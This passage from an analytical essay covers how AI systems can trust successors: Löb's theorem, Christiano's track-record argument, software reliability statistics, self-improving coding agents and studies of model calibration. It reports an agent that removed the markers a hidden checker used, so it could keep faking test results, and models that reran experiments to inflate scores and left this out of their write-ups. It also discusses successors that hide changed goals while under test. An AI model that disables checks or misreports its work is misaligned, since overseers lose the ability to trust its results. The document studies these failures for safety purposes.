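3. A estimates any such quantity as well as people do, so it does not predictably overrate or underrate B.
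4. A wants what people want.
5. Therefore A weighs the creation of B about as well as people could.

An AI choosing a successor never has to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound, or that its own is. Christiano concluded that developers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, because choosing a successor is a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty. If they didn't, they could safely leave it to an AI that reasoned as well as people do.

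The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which covers every quantity, including the value of successors. A system that forecast the weather well but misjudged its successors would not qualify as A. On this argument, any failure is therefore due to poor estimation rather than Löb's theorem, but there is no assurance that a real system will estimate well. The standard in premise 3 is also modest, since people have little practice in valuing minds more capable than their own.

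Even if an AI's estimate of each design is unbiased, its estimate of the design it chooses can be biased. Suppose an AI considers 100 possible successors, all exactly as good as the present version, and its estimates are typically off by about one point in either direction. The best-looking candidate will seem, on average, about 2.5 points better than the present version. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. An Open Philanthropy adviser, in a review that Soares quotes, pointed to a similar fault in Q-learning, a popular method for learning from rewards. Q-learning systematically overrates the situations a program can reach, and the adviser thought the same fault could make a reasoning system overconfident. Researchers corrected it with double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. A predictable error can therefore be corrected,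 as Christiano's argument requires, but only after someone notices it.

### One's own judgement as evidence

Christiano thought an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats those of wise peers. If a colleague with a good record tells an engineer that an update is safe, she becomes more confident that it is. But she doesn't assume that all his conclusions are true, and a log showing that the update destroyed a file would outweigh his opinion. A proof-based parent cannot trust its successor in this qualified way, because it has to endorse every conclusion the successor might prove.

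Christiano applied the idea to a self-referential sentence. Let X be "I give this sentence a probability of less than 50 percent", and suppose the agent learns that it gives X a probability of 49 percent. X is then true, so the agent changes its mind and starts to believe X. He compared this with learning both that one gives an ordinary claim Y a probability of 49 percent and that Y is true. Anyone would then believe Y, because the second fact makes the earlier opinion irrelevant. With X, the first fact implies the second, so the agent learns that X is true by learning what probability it gave X.

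The example works cleanly only if X refers to the agent's opinion at a fixed time. If X is about its opinion at noon, the agent can give X 99 percent at 12:05, because its opinion at noon was still 49 percent. If X is about its current opinion, raising X's probability makes X false, which gives the agent a reason to lower the probability again. Christiano's answer explains how to learn from a past opinion, but an agent that wants a settled present opinion about X still needs something like the slightly imprecise self-knowledge in his earlier work on probabilistic logic.

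Philosophers have tried to state how far people should defer to their future or better-informed selves. Van Fraassen's reflection principle says that people should match the confidence they suppose they will have later. The dated version of X is a counterexample. If someone supposes in the morning that their noon probability for X will be 49 percent, then X is certain to be true on that supposition, so their probability for X given that supposition should be 100 percent, while reflection requires 49 percent.

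In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues proposed a weaker principle called *total trust*. For any quantity Q, such as the number of files an update will save, and any threshold t, it requires that

E(Q, given that the expert's estimate of Q is at least t) ≥ t.

The expert can be another person or a future self. Dorst and colleagues showed that someone who meets this condition would always rather decide using the expert's opinions than their own. Reflection in effect requires the expert to be certain of its own opinions, but this condition does not. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has a similar form, since it also concerns confidence above a threshold.

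Total trust is still a stronger requirement than Christiano's. It covers every quantity, so X violates it too, because X is certainly false if the noon probability is at least 50 percent. A parent could also sensibly defer to a successor about disc routines but not about the successor's own fitness to take over. Total trust also concerns only opinions. Someone who defers to an expert uses the expert's probabilities to pursue their own goals, whereas a parent that hands over control also lets the successor decide which goals to pursue.

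### What the human example establishes

In another exchange in 2013, Steinhardt objected that people seem perfectly able to predict their own future behaviour, and that he had yet to see an argument that AI should be different. A commenter replied that people predict themselves with rules of thumb that often fail, for example by overlooking how a different mood will affect them. Steinhardt answered that people are still somewhat reliable, and that this needed an explanation.

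Christiano, though sceptical of the Löbian obstacle's importance, thought Steinhardt was being slightly unfair, because understanding how people do something can still matter even when we know they can do it. Nobody had a formal account of reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". His essay leaves open the related question of how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy and what exactly it then knows. People's ability to judge themselves is good evidence that such reasoning is possible, but it doesn't give designers a method.

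Yudkowsky doubted that the human case transfers to machines that can read their own code. He wrote that people shown their own source code wouldn't notice a Löbian obstacle, because they have no idea exactly when they will believe something or what would happen if they started editing individual neural circuits. He thought the obstacle appears in the systems that researchers can analyse, which are weaker than human mathematicians but have precisely defined rules for what they will believe.

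One commenter asked why people could then improve their mental habits, or the computer they use to forecast the weather, without facing the obstacle. Yudkowsky had already excluded such cases by restricting "self-modification" to deliberate edits of one's own low-level algorithms. That restriction is reasonable, since a person's record is weak evidence about a brain with rewired circuits. But it doesn't show that track-record evidence becomes useless once an AI can read its own code. Such an AI has all the evidence a person has, plus the code. Large neural networks are also closer to the human case than Yudkowsky's well-defined systems are, because a complete list of a network's numerical settings is not a plain description of when it will believe something.

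The human example might seem to depend on minds being able to do what no machine can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds have such an ability, and Schwarz restates his argument in a 2025 blog post, *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*. Suppose a person's mind is equivalent to a computer program. A program could then list all the mathematical sentences the person accepts, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem there is a true sentence, G, that does not follow from them. But the person can work through Gödel's reasoning, see that G is true and accept it, which is a contradiction.

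Critics have long replied that Gödel's reasoning establishes G only if the accepted sentences are consistent, and the person may have no proof of that. Schwarz objects that Lucas assumes people can reason coherently about their own mathematical beliefs. If a program could list a believer's mathematical beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with Peano arithmetic, then by Löb's theorem they cannot include or imply the arithmetical statement that they are consistent. Schwarz argues that the same holds for a mind no program could match, provided that whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

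In April 2026 a reader pointed out a gap between this result and ordinary self-trust. Someone can believe "My mathematical beliefs are consistent", which is a claim about a person, without believing the very long arithmetical sentence that encodes it. Schwarz accepted the point but still suspected a real paradox.

People who trust their own reasoning usually believe that they are reliable reasoners because their reasoning has mostly worked. This requires no ability that machines lack. If minds are machines, at least one kind of machine already has reasonable self-trust without a soundness proof. If Lucas were right that minds are not machines, the human example would be weaker, because whatever allows people to trust themselves might be missing from every machine.

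### Checking a record with the faculties it tests

A reasoner has to use its own memory and judgement to work out its record. Philosophers call this *epistemic circularity*. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared it to settling doubts about a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest. William Alston argued in 1986 that nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without relying on sense perception at some point. He thought such an argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as perception is in fact reliable. Such an argument would not persuade anyone who already doubted perception.

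Jonathan Vogel gave an example in 2000 of how a circular check can fail. A driver who has never tested her fuel gauge sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though a broken gauge would have given her the same record. An AI would make the same mistake if it approved a thousand updates and then scored each decision by asking itself again whether the update was safe.

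The solution is to use a check that can show when the reasoning was wrong. Before an update, the installer predicts that the file will survive, and afterwards it compares the file with a sealed copy. It still relies on the comparison and on its memory of the prediction, but a mismatch can now reveal a wrong prediction. Some circularity remains for every reasoner, including an engineer who uses her own judgement to decide that a proof checker works, so circularity is not a special objection to track-record evidence.

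The difficulty is more serious when one flaw affects both the judgement and the check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

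Testing may not reveal the shared errors. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails about once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the combined system's failure rate at three in 100 million per hour, more than 300 times too low. Christiano hoped that several supervising systems would rarely fail at once, but for the same reason, this is hard to confirm from a clean record.

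### Standards that pass from parent to successor

An AI's designers decide, at least implicitly, which kinds of reasoning it will count as valid. Christiano considered the worry that they might leave out a pattern of reasoning that people accept. The AI would regard that pattern as an error and design successors that also rejected it, so the omission could become permanent. The resulting system might be effective in general but unable to reason properly about its own behaviour.

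Christiano was sceptical, because an effective reasoner tends to adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions. Suppose an AI lacks the rule that adding two numbers in either order gives the same total. After enough counting, it would notice that the order never mattered and begin to use the rule, at least as suggestive evidence. He thought people acquired their own standards in much this way. Mathematicians have debated the rules of logic and revised them to fit the facts. Even if brains come with some rules built in, natural selection put them there without reasoning logically. Soares similarly expected that any sufficiently advanced AI would have reasons to correct irrationalities in its thinking, so he warned designers to be careful with any safety measure that depended on the AI keeping one.

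Christiano's reply is persuasive for patterns that often affect predictions the AI can check, but weaker for patterns that matter only in rare cases. An AI that treats every risk below one in a million as zero could make excellent everyday predictions for years, and its successors could inherit the habit before anything exposed it. The reply also does not extend to goals, since an AI with the wrong goals can still predict the world well. Christiano assumed from the start that A shared people's goals, so this is more a limit on his conclusion than an error in it.

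He acknowledged that researchers might still need to understand how a system learns to treat a pattern of reasoning as evidence. But he thought they would have to solve that problem to build any human-level AI, and that it had little to do with MIRI's approach. In his view, techniques that "license" an agent to create successors help only if they improve its predictions.

### How much a clean record shows

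A record without failures may only mean that failures are too rare to have shown up yet. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply this "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had a stroke, the upper limit on the risk of stroke is about one in 1,000. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

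Aviation engineers face this problem because regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this demand is not extravagant, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take, on average, to observe one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would have to run for more than 1.1 million years, and ten copies for about 114,000 years.

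Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. If the program has run for s hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

s / (s + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99 percent chance of running another ten without failure, but only an even chance of running another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the system will last that long before testing starts, because the test adds very little evidence.

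Software developers can shorten testing by running many copies at once. A million copies would cut Butler and Finelli's 1.1 million years to just over one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. But they found that this moved the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted.

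The size of this problem depends on how reliable each change has to be. If Christiano is right that only tens of changes matter, a risk of one in 1,000 per change may be low enough, and 3,000 relevant trials without a failure would support it. With a billion changes, the risk would have to be about one in 100 billion per change, and supporting that would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

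However, trials of a successor's everyday behaviour are not trials of its parent's skill at choosing successors. For the second kind of record, Littlewood and Strigini offer another rule, which they applied to methods of developing software. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a chance of

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

of succeeding next time. An AI that had chosen ten good successors would have an 11 in 12 chance of choosing another. It would need 998 successes to reach 999 in 1,000. So if there are only a few dozen changes, each can carry more risk, but the AI also gets less practice at judging them. Developers could lengthen the record by having it assess trial designs that never take control, provided that those designs resemble the ones that will.

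### When the system or its surroundings change

These figures all assume that future trials will resemble past ones. A replacement breaks that assumption even if its surroundings stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the program. They see only one way to gain confidence in a fix, which is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

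Repeated repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Eventually a fix may be as likely to make the program worse as better.

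A system's record can still be evidence of its safety after the system or its environment changes. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), if an assessor is certain that a new version is no worse than the old one, every accident-free mile driven by the old version counts as a mile for the new one. If the assessor has any doubt, the old miles count for less. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car with a clean winter record that will now operate in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the most cautious assumptions consistent with the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 clean winter trials replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter trials add less and less, because they cannot remove the remaining 10 percent of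 doubt.

In that example the car stays the same and only the season changes. An AI choosing a successor, by contrast, has to establish that the new version is no worse. It can use its predecessors' record only to the extent that it already has other evidence for this, such as a comparison of the two designs or tests of the successor.

Developers can limit the damage while they collect new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a vehicle first operates on a small scale and gets more freedom as its record grows. The method suits a successor whose early mistakes are visible and reversible, but it offers less protection if dangerous situations arise only once the successor has full control.

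### Errors that stay hidden during tests

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption and allows failures to cluster. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system with an overall failure rate of 10 percent then has a 90 percent chance of passing every test, however many are run.

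A long enough run without failures can lower a cautious assessor's confidence. A system with a small, independent failure rate should eventually fail, so a very long clean run makes it more plausible that failures come in clusters and have yet to start. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this reversal does not happen if the system might have no faults, but confidence still has a ceiling. Suppose an assessor of a nuclear safety system is 70 percent confident that it has no faults and gives a 10 percent chance to clustered failures. Under the most cautious assumptions, clean tests could never make the assessor more than about 88 percent confident that the system meets the required failure rate.

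A successor that hides its changed goals whenever it might be under test is worse than either case, because it passes every test. Suppose a parent AI assigns a 90 percent chance that its successor is safe, 9 percent that it has an ordinary fault and 1 percent that it has a concealed one. If the tests would catch any ordinary fault but find none, the chance of a concealed fault rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, and more tests of the same kind will never reduce it.

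Christiano gave two answers to such errors that do not depend on a clean record. First, a system must calculate when it is safe to deceive, and earlier versions of the system could monitor that calculation. Second, he proposed choosing designs that a small programming slip could not turn into a capable deceiver, because the designs between the intended one and the deceiver would not work or would be obviously malicious. Both answers require people or earlier systems to understand something about how the successor works, so guarding against concealed errors requires inspection as well as track-record evidence.

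Proofs are open to this kind of doubt too. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers who find an error in a proof are left knowing nothing about the true failure rate. As of 2011, nobody was systematically collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, so there was no good record of how reliable proofs were.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much a little doubt about an analysis matters. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in 10 million per flight, as their certification claims, but the other 10 percent have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new model, with no other information, faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the cases where the analysis was wrong. Safe operation gradually lowers that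 figure, and a weaker "backup" claim based on separate evidence can lower it too. If testing could show that even the badly analysed models had a risk of at most one in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

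## How present AI systems change and judge themselves

Several AI systems now rewrite their own code, and their designers let them rely on tests. The design that inspired them relied on proof.

### Waiting for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function such as the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. A searcher tries out short programs that produce candidate rewrites and proofs. It carries out a rewrite when it finds a proof of the *target theorem*, which has the form

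utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of keeping the present code.

A machine that keeps its present code also keeps searching, so the value of keeping the code already includes any better rewrite the machine would find later. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for another. He assumed that the axioms are consistent, but his conclusion requires them to be sound, because a consistent system can still prove something false about utility.

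Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may never rewrite itself. He acknowledged that it must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and that in some environments it can never prove that a rewrite is worth making. He thought other cases would be easy. Suppose the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in a world where pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A short proof could show that the machine should skip the set-up and press the lever. He also thought it might be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. That looks harder than he suggested. A faster searcher is valuable because the machine can act sooner on what it proves. To justify the change, the machine therefore needs grounds for expecting that acting on its future proofs will be good, and here it runs into the Löbian obstacle. The lever rewrite avoids the obstacle because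 its value doesn't depend on any later proof.

### Testing instead of proving

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for proof because they thought most changes to an AI system could not, in practice, be proven to help. For example, a tool for running tests may help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained.

Their system starts with a single coding agent. The agent consists of a language model, whose internal settings never change, and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

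1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. High scorers with few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in all.
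5. A working child joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The first agent solved 20 percent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent. The first agent's descendants had gained the ability to replace a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. These changes also helped when the agents ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent scored 19 percent and the best one 59.5 percent.

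Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the first agent did all the editing, and the gains soon levelled off. In the other, the system always built on the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored below their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have cut it off.

On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 percent on both, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. The best agent's drop is probably a small example of the optimizer's curse, in which the top scorer among many candidates tends to owe part of its score to luck, though ordinary sampling error could also explain it. The lower figure is still more than double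 the first agent's score.

### Good scores and good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). For each agent in a finished search, they compared the score used to choose parents with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for a similar system called SICA, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Weighting all agents equally raises the Darwin Gödel Machine's correlation to 0.41. Noise may explain some of the weakness, since a score from only a few tasks is a poor predictor.

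Their own system judges an agent by the share of tests passed by its whole *clade*, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 9 of 20 each, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its two children pass 14 of 20 each. A does better than B individually, but A's clade has passed 50 percent of its tests and B's has passed 60 percent, so the system is more likely to build on B.

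At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either creates a child or tests one existing agent on one more task. It creates a child whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests. To choose a parent, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade, based on the clade's results, and takes the highest. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so those clades are still chosen sometimes. The clade measure correlated at 0.78 with the quality of an agent's descendants, after Wang and colleagues excluded the test results that would have revealed that quality.

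The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started at 40 percent on a set of 60 tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent, a difference of only two tasks. The reduction in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Part of the improvement carried over to tasks from a related benchmark that were not used in the search, where its score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent.

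Wang and colleagues also proved that a search with exact knowledge of each clade's prospects could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that testers can repeat any trial under the same conditions, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The first two assumptions suit a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm, but not an installer that might erase the only copy of a file.

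For a parent system choosing a successor, the weak correlation matters more than the benchmark gains because it is direct evidence that skill at ordinary tasks poorly predicts how good a system's own successors will be. Wang and colleagues propose judging a system by how its descendants perform, which works only if developers can create whole families of successors and discard them.

### An agent that disabled its test

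Zhang and colleagues also used their loop to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a very long history of earlier work to read, it sometimes made up a test run with passing results. To detect this, the agent's code put markers in the log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and a hidden function lowered the agent's score.

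One agent earned a perfect score of 2 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the hidden checking function looked for, despite an instruction not to change them, so the function found nothing and the model could keep inventing results. Another agent scored 1.67 by working on the actual problem, for example by deleting invented results from the output. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking function.

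This happened in a single run of 150 rounds, with only three tasks per agent, so we can't infer from it how common such gaming is. It does show that selection by score can favour a change that disables the measurement. Requiring a proof would not have prevented the edit, because the edit did raise the score, and a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved the edit useful. The error was in the specification, and someone had to look beyond the score to find it.

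None of these systems has to prove that its successor reasons soundly, so their progress shows that the Löbian obstacle does not stop self-improvement. Their progress doesn't show that goals stay fixed. The benchmarks counted solved programming tasks, and nobody measured the agents' broader goals. Any such goals would have come mainly from the language model, which the agents could not alter, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal a change in them. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but warned that if benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-modification could make misalignment worse with each generation.

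The agents also never replaced their parents, which stayed in the archive for reuse. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by letting agents edit the procedure that proposes and applies improvements. But *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that one unchanging program could simulate even this process if the outside resources stayed the same. Such edits may make the search much more efficient without changing what the system can compute in principle.

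### Predicting their own success

When nobody can run a decisive test, an AI has to estimate whether its work, or a copy's work, will succeed. Its estimates are *well calibrated* if, for example, the work succeeds about 70 percent of the time when the AI gives it a 70 percent chance. Researchers also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50 percent for random guessing.

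Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, but Anthropic's Claude models improved as they became more capable.

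Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their own record. Each model could accept or decline each of nine successive contracts, gaining $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and told it the result of every contract it accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. It already had some ability to tell which tasks it could solve. That ability did not improve, but declining more contracts let the model benefit from it. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost no profit. Every model still expected to solve more than half the tasks, although its choices were roughly rational given its estimates.

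Christiano's argument requires an agent that estimates its own reliability about as well as people estimate such things. The contracts gave models the kind of evidence he had in mind, a track record, but some models used only part of it and others used little of it. A track record therefore helps only a system that has learned how to weigh it.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model judge another copy's work, which is closer to a parent system judging its successor. The judge could read the code and the finished change but could not run tests. On 100 difficult programming tasks, all three models predicted success at least twice as often as it occurred.

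Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs improved its calibration. In one case, a reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85 percent chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave out the new field and gave the change 25 percent, and the change failed. Across all tasks, this instruction cut the average calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad changes. Rescaling its original estimates to match the results left an error of only 1 point. People with access to a model's record can therefore correct its confidence even when the model doesn't.

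Using several models as judges may add less protection than it seems to. When the three models estimated their chances of success before starting work, they agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13 percent of those agreements were correct. Shared errors of this kind would undermine Christiano's proposal to have several systems supervise a new one.

Other studies measured AI systems' confidence in different kinds of work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked agents for their confidence during long tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models how sure they were of their answers to research questions, and *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry.

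| What the model judged | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code changes (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| The same | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Long tasks, halfway through (*Last Step Matters*) | Language model agents | 77% | 31% |
| Answers to research questions (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 82% |
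| Open conjectures (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) | A frontier model | 62% | 10% |

Stated confidence in the table varies much less than actual success, so the largest errors come from the hardest tasks. The estimates can still be useful for ranking. The model solved three of the eight conjectures it gave an 80 to 89 percent chance of solving, but only two of the 42 it gave a 50 to 59 percent chance.

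Not all models are overconfident. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its finished programs, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own by more than 10 points. On one very large program, both guessed scores of about 70 percent when the true scores were 7 and 14.5 percent. On the questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an average calibration error of 7 points, close to the one human tester's 5. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models were overconfident by 13 to 41 points before starting command-line tasks, and a small model had the largest gap.

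Training can also reduce the error. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a fairly small model for stating confidence that matched its eventual results in text-based games. The model got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at the tasks. It did not clearly learn to tell a bad attempt from a good one at the same task.

These errors differ from the Löbian obstacle. A proof-based agent can't approve even a sound successor as strong as itself, whereas most of these models approve too much. The size and direction of the error also vary with the model, the task and the training, so a general limit on self-trust doesn't seem to be the cause. Good test results may not carry over to real use, however. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic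 said a model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### When models report their own results

An AI that judges its successors must also report what it finds. The research group Epoch AI examined such reports in an experiment on whether models can do AI research unaided. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

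Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have relied on techniques it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that chance variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also made the methods look more original than they were.

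The experiment covers one research problem and two models, so the 15 percent is a rough guide to what AI could do in research at the time. The misleading write-ups are more relevant to self-trust. Poor calibration can't fully explain them, because the models had noted the flaw while they worked. So better estimates would not be enough for a parent that relies on a successor's account of its own tests. The parent would need to see the complete list of experiments, including failed ones, or repeat the tests itself.

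### Proof as a tool

In mathematics, a reader can have a formal proof checked instead of relying on the author's account. A proof assistant such as Lean contains a small program, the *kernel*, that checks every step. The search for the proof can use guesses, analogies or a language model's suggestions, because a correct kernel will reject any invalid proof that results. Fallenstein and Soares's agent is divided in the same way, into a sophisticated suggester that nobody has to trust and a simple verifier.

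Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked this way in 2024 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean. A neural network then proposed proof steps, and Lean checked them. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved.

A system that searches by heuristics can therefore produce difficult proofs with no faulty steps, provided that something reliable checks them. AlphaProof didn't need well-calibrated confidence, since a failed attempt used only time and computing. Nor did anyone have to prove that its neural network reasons soundly. Its success is little evidence of how far to trust such a network's judgement on questions that no formal proof checker can check.

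Trust in the kernel depends on three things. First, people have to read the final statement and its definitions, because the kernel would also accept a proof of a badly translated problem. Second, they have to accept Lean's rules. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that the rules of an earlier version of Lean are consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when we add any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar relied on much the same assumption, and by Gödel's theorem Lean can't prove its own consistency. Third, the kernel's code and the hardware have to work correctly. Experts can inspect the code because it is short, and other people have written separate checkers, though separately written programs can share mistakes.

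Mathematicians trust the kernel because they have inspected it, compared it with other checkers and used it for years without finding that it had certified a false theorem they relied on. Their trust in a tool for checking proofs therefore rests on evidence close to the human-like kind that the sceptical Open Philanthropy adviser had in mind.

An AI could use Lean in the same way to check changes to its own code, as long as the kernel stayed the same. If it replaced the kernel with an equally strong one, it could not rely on a Lean proof that everything the new kernel accepts is true, but developers could inspect the new kernel and run both side by side. Stating the right theorem would probably be harder. An olympiad problem takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but nobody has a comparable definition of what it would mean for a successor to keep the original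 AI's goals.
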